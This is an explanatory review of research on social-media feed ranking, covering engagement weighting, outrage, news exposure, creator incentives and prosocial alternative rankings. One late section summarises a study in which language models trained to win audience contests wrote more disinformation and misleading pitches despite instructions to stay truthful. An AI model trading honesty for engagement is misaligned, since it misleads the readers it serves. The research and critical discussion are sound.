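In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured what people want by asking them about 19 general values, such as caring, tradition and tolerance, rather than about individual tweets. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users who matched the population by ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts by accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human ratings scored the values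 in each post.

The researchers looked only at posts from accounts people followed, which isolates how the "For You" feed selected among those posts. Posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition were more likely to reach the feed, while posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature were less likely to.

To compare these results with what people valued, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation, which in its standard form is

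ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values, 19, and d is the gap between a value's place in the person's own ranking and its place in the other ranking. A ρ of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Converting ρ back into a typical gap shows the size of the effect.

| Ranking compared with the person's own | Average ρ | Typical gap |
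| --- | --- | --- |
| Values in posts by followed accounts | 0.302 | 6.5 places |
| A random order | 0 | 7.7 places |
| Values that X's algorithm amplified | −0.150 | 8.3 places |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X's algorithm ranks posts from those accounts in an order that matches those values slightly less well than a random order would.

The amplification figures also seem to pool all participants, with one figure for each value. If so, the negative correlation means that X tended to amplify values that people rank low. It doesn't establish that X detected what Ana in particular objects to and showed her more of it.

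### Why replies may be responsible

The study offers a possible reason for the mismatch. For the next 24 hours, the extension recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to.

| Average correlation with own values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
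| Values that X amplified, repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but whether they replied had little to do with their values, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that went against theirs. Because the formula weighted replies so heavily, Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a Democrat argues with an infuriating post, the model predicts that she will reply to similar posts, and the formula ranks the next one higher.

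The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of people's own reactions covers 961 actions by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement overall, it includes only about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the data by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That could be true only of replies, which are a small part of engagement.

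The partisan gap has several possible causes. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more willing to engage with posts they dislike. The study also found that the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so Republicans may see fewer posts they want to argue with. In the repeat study, X's choices matched Republicans' values very slightly, so the finding of a mismatch is much firmer for Democrats than for Republicans.

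### X's response

X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied to the coverage in a post on 18 August 2026, which Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduces. He acknowledged that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait" (posts designed to make them angry), and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. But he said this was no longer true. The month before, X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

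Bier may have meant the bonus for mutual follows in the August weights, which adds 15 points to the reply weight. The bonus helps friends' posts compete, but an angry reply to a stranger still earns the usual 5 points.

Bier gave no data for the tenfold reduction. Engadget's writer doubted it based on their own feed, which is weak evidence too. The study's feeds date from 2024, so they can't be used to tell whether the 2026 change worked.

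### What fills the ranked feed

X's ranking changes more than the anger and values in a feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred Americans would have seen under each feed setting in the summer of 2023.

| | Chronological | Ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes on the middle post | 40 | 933 |
| Comments on the middle post | 3 | 56 |
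| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The "middle post" is the median. Posts in the ranked feed were far more popular, though partly because ranking had shown them to more people. Both feeds averaged about five comments for every 100 likes, so this comparison offers little sign that X picked out posts with unusually many replies for their likes, despite the large reply weight. We can't tell from this ratio whether the replies were angry.

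The largest change was a drop in posts from news outlets. Entertainment accounts filled more of that space than activists did, so a person who switched to the ranked feed would have seen more jokes and celebrities as well as more politics.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected and found a similar drop in the reach of news accounts. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many people's feeds each account appeared in. The New York Times appeared in 56 chronological feeds but only 23 ranked ones, and the Associated Press fell from 52 to 12. Elon Musk's account rose from 94 to 179.

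Part of this loss reflects the advantage a chronological feed gives frequent posters such as news agencies. Efstratiou and colleagues also found that accounts lost exposure if many of their tweets linked to other websites, as news outlets' tweets usually do. The company may want to keep people on its own platform, so the fall in news isn't necessarily a result of people's reactions to it.

To find out what the accounts that gained exposure had in common, the researchers used a language model to label tweets that stirred up conflict. Accounts that posted more of these tweets gained exposure. So did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted, and his replies and retweets had the largest effect. Accounts that posted more about politics lost exposure once the researchers adjusted for how much conflict they stirred up.

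Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for these and other differences. Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones. The results suggest that the algorithm favoured provocation and closeness to Musk more than conservative opinions. However, they are correlations, and Musk may have replied to some accounts because the algorithm had already shown them to him. The label for conflict is also rough, since the researchers checked it against only 200 tweets rated by one of them.

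Studies disagree about whether ranking shows people more of their own side. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that for 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified tweets from the far-left accounts they followed by 22% (margin of error 5% to 43%). Tweets from right-leaning accounts they followed may have lost exposure, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a gain. Gauthier and colleagues, who also counted posts from accounts people didn't follow, found that the conservative share of Democrats' political content rose from 5.4% to 9.3% in the ranked feed. Both results could be true if the algorithm favours like-minded accounts among those people follow but also adds posts from opponents they don't follow, though neither study tested this.

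### Chronological feeds with worse content

Chronological feeds can be worse than ranked ones in some ways, despite the evidence that ranking adds anger. In 2020, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed for three months around the US election. Cunningham and colleagues report that people spent less time on both platforms, but a larger share of what they saw was untrustworthy. Twitter's long-running experiment, which has kept a random group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, had a similar result for posts the company classed as "marginally abusive".

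The last column below combines the first two. For Facebook and Instagram, it assumes that the number of posts people saw fell by the same proportion as the time they spent.

| Chronological group | Use | Share of poor content | Implied total of poor content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time | untrustworthy, up 70% | up about 36% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time | untrustworthy, up 20% | up about 8% |
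| Twitter | 38% fewer posts a day | marginally abusive, up about 8% | down about 33% |

On Facebook, people on the chronological feed probably saw more untrustworthy content in total, even though they used the site less. On Twitter, a slightly larger share of the posts that users of the chronological feed saw was abusive, but they saw so many fewer posts that their total exposure to abuse was a third lower. Whether Twitter's chronological feed was better for them depends on whether harm comes from the share of posts that are abusive or from the total number of abusive posts.

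These results don't necessarily contradict the claim that engagement ranking favours poor content, because the ranked feeds also included quality filters. Suppose that 4% of the posts in a chronological feed are untrustworthy, that ranking by predicted engagement alone doubles this to 8%, and that quality filters then cut it to 2.4%. The chronological feed would have 67% more untrustworthy content than the finished one, close to the Facebook figure. Someone who compared only these two feeds might conclude that engagement ranking protects people, although it doubled the share of untrustworthy posts before the filters reduced it.

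The same figures could arise if engagement ranking had no effect on untrustworthy content, or even reduced it. To tell these possibilities apart, a company would need a third group whose feed was ranked by predicted engagement without quality filters. Facebook's test with fewer quality terms came closest, but the published results report how active people were, not how much untrustworthy content they saw.

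The experiments and the audits of anger also measured different faults. A furious post from a reputable newspaper counts as angry but trustworthy. If a company filters out unreliable sources but not angry posts, its ranked feed can be both angrier and more reliable than a chronological one.

### What companies found about quality

Platforms have better data on this question than outsiders do. Many participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores. They said the relationship didn't hold everywhere but was often strong and a serious problem for ranking. It was stronger for political and health content, and stronger for sharing than for other reactions, especially when posts passed through long chains of people.

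In 2019 an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system. The same year, Facebook found that people outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mostly reposted material that had already drawn many reactions elsewhere. Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022, and between 60% and 80% of the entries failed basic checks set by the Integrity Institute, for example because they were copied or came from anonymous accounts.

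Those lists are the weakest of the three examples, because they cover only a handful of extreme cases and include no ordinary posts for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that if a feed uses both predicted engagement and quality, nobody can tell from the posts people saw how the two are related.

Suppose there are 400 candidate posts, 100 of each kind below. A post gets into the feed if it is engaging, good or both.

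| | High quality | Low quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High predicted engagement | 100 shown | 100 shown |
| Low predicted engagement | 100 shown | 100 hidden |

Among all 400 candidates, engagement and quality are unrelated, since half of the engaging posts are good and so are half of the others. But among the 300 posts in the feed, only half of the engaging posts are good, while all of the unengaging ones are. An analyst who studied the feed would find that engaging posts are worse on average, only because the feed excluded posts that were neither engaging nor good.

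The opposite error is also possible. If engaging posts really are worse but a strict filter removes every poor post, the analyst will find no difference in quality within the feed. Comparing the average quality of ranked and chronological feeds doesn't solve the problem either, because the filters raise the ranked feed's average.

A company can avoid this by scoring all the candidates, including those it doesn't show, or by showing a small random sample. Outsiders rarely have access to either. Recording every post by the accounts a person follows, as Epstein and colleagues did, partly solves the problem. The workshop's participants felt they had enough evidence to infer a real negative relationship despite the difficulty. Their agreement is some support for that conclusion, since it came from people at several competing platforms, but the conclusion is hard to check because most of the evidence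 remains inside the companies.

### Why results may not carry over between platforms

Nearly all the independent evidence here comes from Twitter and X, and ranking could have a different effect on a platform that connects people differently. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) explored this with simulated users in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, because nobody can rebuild a real platform's connections while holding everything else constant.

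The researchers simulated four designs. One had separate communities like Reddit's, another had friends, groups and pages like Facebook's, and a third had followers like Twitter's. In the fourth, modelled on TikTok, any post could reach anyone. They ran each design with the newest posts first and with the most popular first, and repeated every run ten times. Quality ranged from −1 to 1.

| Design | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, most popular first |
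| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Popularity ranking modestly improved quality in two of the designs. The simulated users reshared a post only if its quality met their personal standard, so reshares carried some information about quality. In the TikTok-like design, the first posts to collect reactions stayed at the top for everyone, and later posts had little chance to rise. The results were close to random, with average quality ranging from −0.24 in one run to 0.44 in another, depending on which posts happened to come first. Early luck also shaped the results of the Music Lab experiment, but to a lesser degree.

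The simulation suggests that findings about Twitter may not apply to every feed. But we can learn little from it about the real TikTok, which predicts each viewer's response separately and deliberately tries out new videos. Both practices would weaken the lock-in. The simulation also assumes that people use quality as a condition for sharing, which is the point in dispute. If outrage made users more likely to share posts regardless of quality, popularity ranking could do worse in the Facebook-like and Twitter-like designs too.

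### From what people see to what they think

Changing what people see is much easier than changing their attitudes. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues concluded more generally that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for typical experiments to measure.

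Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If two groups each have n people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an effect of size δ to equal two standard errors, each group needs

n = 8/δ²

Detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, like the one on the anger in tweets, takes about 36 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 0.02 takes 20,000. Asking people the same questions before and after the experiment reduces the number, but small effects still require very large samples. A null result may therefore mean that an effect is small rather than zero, and a small shift across millions of voters could still matter.

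Milli and colleagues found that readers thought worse of the other political side straight after reading tweets from the ranked feed. This reaction was to individual tweets and may fade within minutes.

Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment, in which they paid 4,965 active X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in 2023. Neither feed had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between supporters of the two parties. But among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on some current issues.

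| People who began on the chronological feed | Stayed | Switched to ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). The 3,759 people who began on the ranked feed showed no comparable shift in the other direction when they switched to the chronological feed.

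Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that people keep following the accounts they discover. The ranked feed led some people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have kept appearing after those people returned to chronological order. By the end, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't switched. This could also explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect, since they only turned ranking off for people who had used it for years. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply respond differently, in ways that age, education and the other recorded traits don't capture.

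It is also unclear whether maximising engagement caused the political shift. The experiment tested X's whole system, including any preferences its owner had built in. An algorithm with the same objective could also favour the left on a platform with different users. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

All of these comparisons probably understate the full effect of ranking, because ranking also influences the chronological feed. If a user followed an account two years ago because the ranked feed showed it to her, that account's posts now count as part of the baseline. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small number of people, while everyone else went on posting for a ranked audience. If ranking has led people to write angrier posts, those posts appear in the chronological feed too, so the comparison leaves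 out that effect.

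## How creators adapt to what is rewarded

The audits treated the supply of posts as fixed, but ranking can also change it. People who post can usually see how many likes, replies and shares each post gets, and many depend on an audience for money or influence. If provocative posts do better, some people will write more of them. The supply can change even if nobody alters their style, because people whose posts do well have a reason to post more, and those whose posts do badly may give up.

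### A contest between two creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into clickbait. Clickbait here means anything that raises engagement but makes the post worse for the viewer, such as a misleading headline or a gratuitous insult. In their simplest example, q is the amount of quality, g is the amount of clickbait, and

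engagement = q + g

viewer's utility = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γ × g

Here t is the viewer's tolerance for clickbait, and α is the value of a post that took no effort. The effort clickbait takes, γ, is less than 1, so raising engagement with clickbait always takes less effort than raising it with quality. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their post, and loses that effort either way. Viewers skip any post with a utility below zero, so the platform shows the most engaging post they would accept.

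Clickbait takes little effort to add, so a creator competing for the top place adds as much as the viewer will tolerate. That limit is t × (q + α), where q is the post's quality. If t and α are both 1, a post with a quality of 0.2 can carry 1.2 units of clickbait, and a post with a quality of 0.8 can carry 1.8. The best posts therefore carry the most clickbait, since even a good post loses the contest without it. Viewers skip a poor post that has too much. A newspaper might put a lurid headline on a careful investigation because readers will forgive the headline if the reporting is good enough.

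Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and clickbait rise together in every equilibrium if viewers are equally tolerant of clickbait and it takes some effort to produce. An equilibrium is a set of strategies where no creator could gain by changing only their own.

Now suppose there are two creators and clickbait takes no effort. Neither can settle on a fixed quality, because the other could win by doing slightly better. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. A post of quality q then wins with probability q, which exactly offsets the effort of making it, and the better of the two posts has an average quality of 2/3. If the platform ranks by quality instead, creators choose their quality in the same way but leave out the clickbait. If it picks a post at random, creators make no effort because it wouldn't improve their chances.

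| Ranking rule | Quality shown | Clickbait shown | Engagement | Viewer's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement, free clickbait | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When clickbait takes creators no effort, engagement ranking gets them to work as hard on quality as quality ranking does, but the clickbait cancels the whole benefit to viewers. Immorlica and colleagues prove that viewers would be better off with effortless posts picked at random, provided that viewers are all alike and an effortless post has some value to them (α above zero). If α is zero or negative, engagement ranking and random choice both leave viewers with nothing. In a slightly different version of the model, where viewers differ in their tolerance for clickbait, engagement ranking beats random choice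 in some cases and does worse in others.

The second row of the table shows that average quality falls when clickbait takes more effort to produce, because creators still need clickbait to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. But viewers wouldn't benefit in this example, where making clickbait effortless raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 and lowers viewers' utility from 0.08 to 0.

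Ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality if viewers fall into enough groups with very different tolerances. A creator can then realistically compete for only one group at a time and has little reason to invest in quality. With ten suitably spaced groups, the average quality that viewers get can be as low as 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking.

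The model assumes that viewers can judge a post before they open it, which makes engagement ranking look better than it is, since much clickbait works because viewers can't. It also assumes that the platform can observe quality directly, which real platforms can't do, so it overstates how well quality ranking would work.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in Twitter data from 1,730 survey participants. They measured clickbait by the anger of the tweet's author and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Among non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was close to zero. This is poor evidence for the model because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the two will be correlated even if angry tweets are no better than others.

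### Creators who choose their own click rate

A bandit algorithm normally treats each item's click rate as a fixed fact to discover, but a creator can change it with a new title or thumbnail. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, give each item a fixed value μ to people who open it, and let its creator choose the click rate s. The creator wants as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks too, but also wants the title to match the content. One version of its payoff from showing an item is

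payoff = s × μ − λ × (s − μ)²

where λ is the importance of an honest title. With λ = 5, the platform does best when s is 1.1 times μ.

Suppose the best item has a μ of 0.8 and no rival is above 0.7. The platform would like the best item to have a click rate of 0.88, for a payoff of 0.672. If the creator exaggerates until everyone clicks, the payoff falls to 0.6. The most that a rival could offer is about 0.515, so a platform that always picks the highest payoff will keep showing the exaggerated item. Its creator has no reason to tone it down. The platform loses 0.072 per showing, or 3,600 over 50,000 showings, even though it knows every item's value and click rate. (The paper puts the loss at 0.1 or more, but its formula gives 0.072.)

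More data can't solve this problem, so Kleine Buening and colleagues propose deterring creators with the threat of removal. Their algorithm favours the items that could plausibly have the highest value, but permanently drops any item whose click rate is clearly too high or too low for its value. To judge this, it allows a margin of error in the click rate of √(2 ln T / n) after n showings out of a planned total of T. With T = 50,000, the margin is about 0.15 after 1,000 showings and 0.05 after 10,000. Creators of popular items therefore have less room to exaggerate without getting caught, and they also have more to lose if their items are dropped.

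They tested the threat on four simulated creators, who adjusted their click rates after each of 20 periods of 50,000 showings. Under an ordinary confidence-bound algorithm, all four kept their click rates close to 1. Under the new algorithm, the best creator settled near the rate the platform wanted, while weaker ones continued to exaggerate. The new algorithm did worse at first, because it dropped all the items and then had to choose among them at random.

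The method requires a measure of value that creators can't inflate, so watch time alone wouldn't be enough.

### What people learn from likes

Creators in these models foresee how the platform will respond. Real people are more likely to post something, see how it does and adjust. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who tended to be less political, had tweeted about a passenger forced off a United Airlines flight.

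The researchers trained software on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage. They then tested whether the likes and shares a person's outraged tweets received one day predicted how much outrage the person expressed the next day. They controlled for how often the person tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets.

When feedback on people's outraged tweets doubled, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Feedback on negative tweets in general had a smaller effect in the politically engaged group and none in the other group, so people weren't simply learning to be more negative.

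Compounding 2% or 3% a day over a year would be wrong, because the increase depends on unusually high feedback and the effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that long-standing users had already adjusted. If so, the study would miss most of what they had learned.

The results held when the researchers controlled for events on particular days, such as major news, which could also produce this pattern by making people angrier and more generous with likes for several days. Two experiments with a total of 240 people on a simulated Twitter also supported the idea that feedback increases outrage.

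Users in more ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to feedback. The researchers concluded that people follow the norms of their network whatever their own preferences. A ranked feed that shows outraged posts to more people could therefore encourage outrage in two ways, by bringing those posts more likes and by making outrage look more normal than it is. The study didn't test either effect because it had no data on how Twitter ranked the tweets.

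### Parties and publishers after 2018

The most direct testimony that creators changed their posts because of ranking comes from Facebook's internal documents about its "meaningful social interactions" change of January 2018, which gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes an internal report from April 2019 in which two Facebook researchers described what political parties had told them. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

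Some parties went further and said the new algorithm had affected their policies, "leading them into more extreme policy positions", according to a passage quoted in CBS News' *European political parties complained*.

Publishers complained too. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, e-mailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

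BuzzFeed and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to say that an algorithm made it do so. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own posts. But the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and Facebook's researchers had little to gain by exaggerating it. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook caused those divisions, but it doesn't address whether parties changed what they posted.

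An independent analysis of Polish party posts, described in a Washington Post report reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), partly supports the parties' account. Before 2018, both positive and negative posts did well, but afterwards negative ones were more likely to get a high number of shares. The analysis doesn't establish that Facebook's formula caused the change, since Polish politics may also have become more bitter.

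The evidence from Spain has the same weakness. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking formula.

In the US, researchers found that shares of posts by local Republican parties had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. They thought Facebook's 2018 ranking change might be responsible but couldn't be sure, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The result doesn't show whether either party changed its posts.

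### Copying what already works

Creators can also respond to ranking without writing anything. The page networks in Kosovo and Macedonia, described earlier, mostly reposted material that had already drawn many reactions, so they could choose posts that worked without understanding why outrage or surprise draws reactions.

Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that the networks' pages together reached 140 million US users a month shortly before the 2020 election. According to Sydney Business Insights, 75% of these users had never followed any of the pages. About 105 million people a month therefore saw the posts because Facebook recommended them or someone they knew shared them.

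Copying makes selection stronger. Suppose one post in 1,000 is exceptionally provocative. If creators only write new posts, the next 1,000 will contain about one more like it. If 50 pages each repost it, the feed has 51 copies to choose from, and a viewer who missed the original has many more chances to see it. Platforms can limit this by detecting duplicates, but the networks' reach suggests that Facebook's limits weren't working well at the time.

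### What experiments on viewers leave out

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds has focused too much on whether they change viewers' beliefs. People who post also learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Clementson calls this a "selection environment". On this view, feeds could have seriously damaged the supply of information even though the 2020 experiments detected no change in political attitudes.

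Cunningham and colleagues note that the platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who make posts. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argued in a commentary on the 2020 experiments that the influence of audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. The evidence can't yet support that claim, since hardly anyone has measured the effect.

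Experiments on viewers don't capture how creators adapt, because creators respond to their whole audience. Suppose a provocative post reaches 50% more people in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. If researchers move 1% of users to a chronological feed, the post's advantage falls from 50% to 49.5%. Creators wouldn't notice such a small change, so they would have no reason to post differently.

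The paired comparison of Twitter feeds, which found a gap of ten percentage points in angry political tweets, has the same limit. If ranking has also raised the share of angry tweets in the chronological feed by, say, seven points, its full effect is 17 points. If it has encouraged people to write calmer tweets, the full effect is less than ten. We can't tell which has happened by comparing the two feeds alone.

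A better test would randomise creators' rewards. A platform could, for example, stop counting predicted replies when ranking posts from a random group of creators, leave the formula unchanged for others, and track what both groups post over the next year. If creators adapt to what is rewarded, the first group should gradually post less provocative material, and those who depend most on their reach should change the most. Researchers would need to count everything each group posted, because the ranking affects which posts viewers see.

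Creators also copy one another, so changes in one group could spread to the other. A platform could reduce this problem by changing the formula for whole countries or language communities at different, randomly chosen times. It would then have to distinguish creators who changed their style from those who stopped posting or had just joined, because these cases need different remedies.

Such tests are feasible. The Google experiment that reserved a place for fresh videos divided both videos and viewers into groups, and creators whose videos got more early exposure uploaded more within a month. The same design could also measure what kinds of videos creators make.

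### Posts written to win an audience

Language models could make this adaptation much faster, because a creator can generate several versions of a post and keep whichever does best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from such contests. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the audiences by playing 20 people with different biographies.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the social media task, a model wrote two posts about the same news article, and the simulated people commented on both and chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning posts. Another also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new articles and used GPT-4o to check the posts for disinformation. They repeated the experiment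 with a second simulated audience, described only by facts such as age, sex and income.

In the main result, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from one model, one training method and one audience.

| Model and training | Contests won against the original, first audience | Posts with disinformation, before and after | Change, first audience | Change, second audience |
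| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 1.66% and 3.97% | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% and 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 7.78% and 6.64% | −15% | −25% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% and 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

The "7.5%" means that the trained model won 57.5% of contests instead of 50%. The rise in disinformation is large in relative terms, but is about three more posts in every 100. Across both audiences, disinformation rose in three of the eight comparisons and fell in five. Llama became more truthful each time while still winning more contests. The checking was also rough for such small changes, since GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 18 of the 20 social media posts they examined for disinformation.

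The results were more consistent in two other tasks. When the models wrote sales pitches, misleading claims became more common in all eight comparisons, though some of the increases were within the margin of error. When they wrote political campaign messages, populist rhetoric also became more common in all eight. For Qwen with the first audience, it rose from 27% of messages to 30%. These changes occurred despite instructions to stay truthful.

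The source article for one of the social media posts reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The original model gave no figure. The version trained only on winning posts gave the correct figure, and the version also trained on comments wrote that the attack had killed 80. Such an error could arise because the simulated audience chose between posts and had no reason to check either against the article.

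El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Gains with a simulated audience can therefore carry over to a human one, at least for advertising. Nobody tested whether real readers would also prefer the less truthful news posts. El and Zou point out that real readers can use outside knowledge to penalise invented facts, which might make disinformation less rewarding than it was in the simulation.

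## What happens when the objective is changed

If ranking by predicted engagement causes the pattern described so far, a feed with a different objective should show people different posts. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports one of the most direct tests, on Bluesky, a social network where users can choose among feed algorithms. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks during the 2024 presidential election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of the large platforms, another was chronological, and a third gave less weight to politically extreme users. The third feed reduced people's exposure to moralised and emotional posts about political groups and gave them a more accurate idea of how others talk about politics.

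Northwestern University (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial. People encountered less toxic content, and their experience of the platform stayed about the same or improved slightly. The second finding is more informative, because a feed that lowers the scores of extreme users is bound to contain fewer extreme posts. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

### Five rankings on three platforms

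*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first batch of posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before any appeared. The control group's posts went through the same server, with the same half-second delay, and came back unchanged.

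| Ranking | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by six constructive qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for insults, threats, moral outrage and similar qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties |
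| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reputable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

Software scored each post's qualities from its text. The second ranking combined them as

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging is the average of the six constructive scores, and toxicity is the average of four scores that include insult and threat. Persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose a calm post scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.1 for both toxicity and persuasion, while a well-argued but furious post scores 0.7 for bridging and 0.5 for both of the others. Sorting by bridging alone puts the furious post first. Subtracting the weighted toxicity and persuasion scores puts the calm post ahead,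 by 0.5 to 0.2. Neither formula uses a prediction of what the viewer will do, although the platforms' own rankings had already chosen the posts the researchers sorted.

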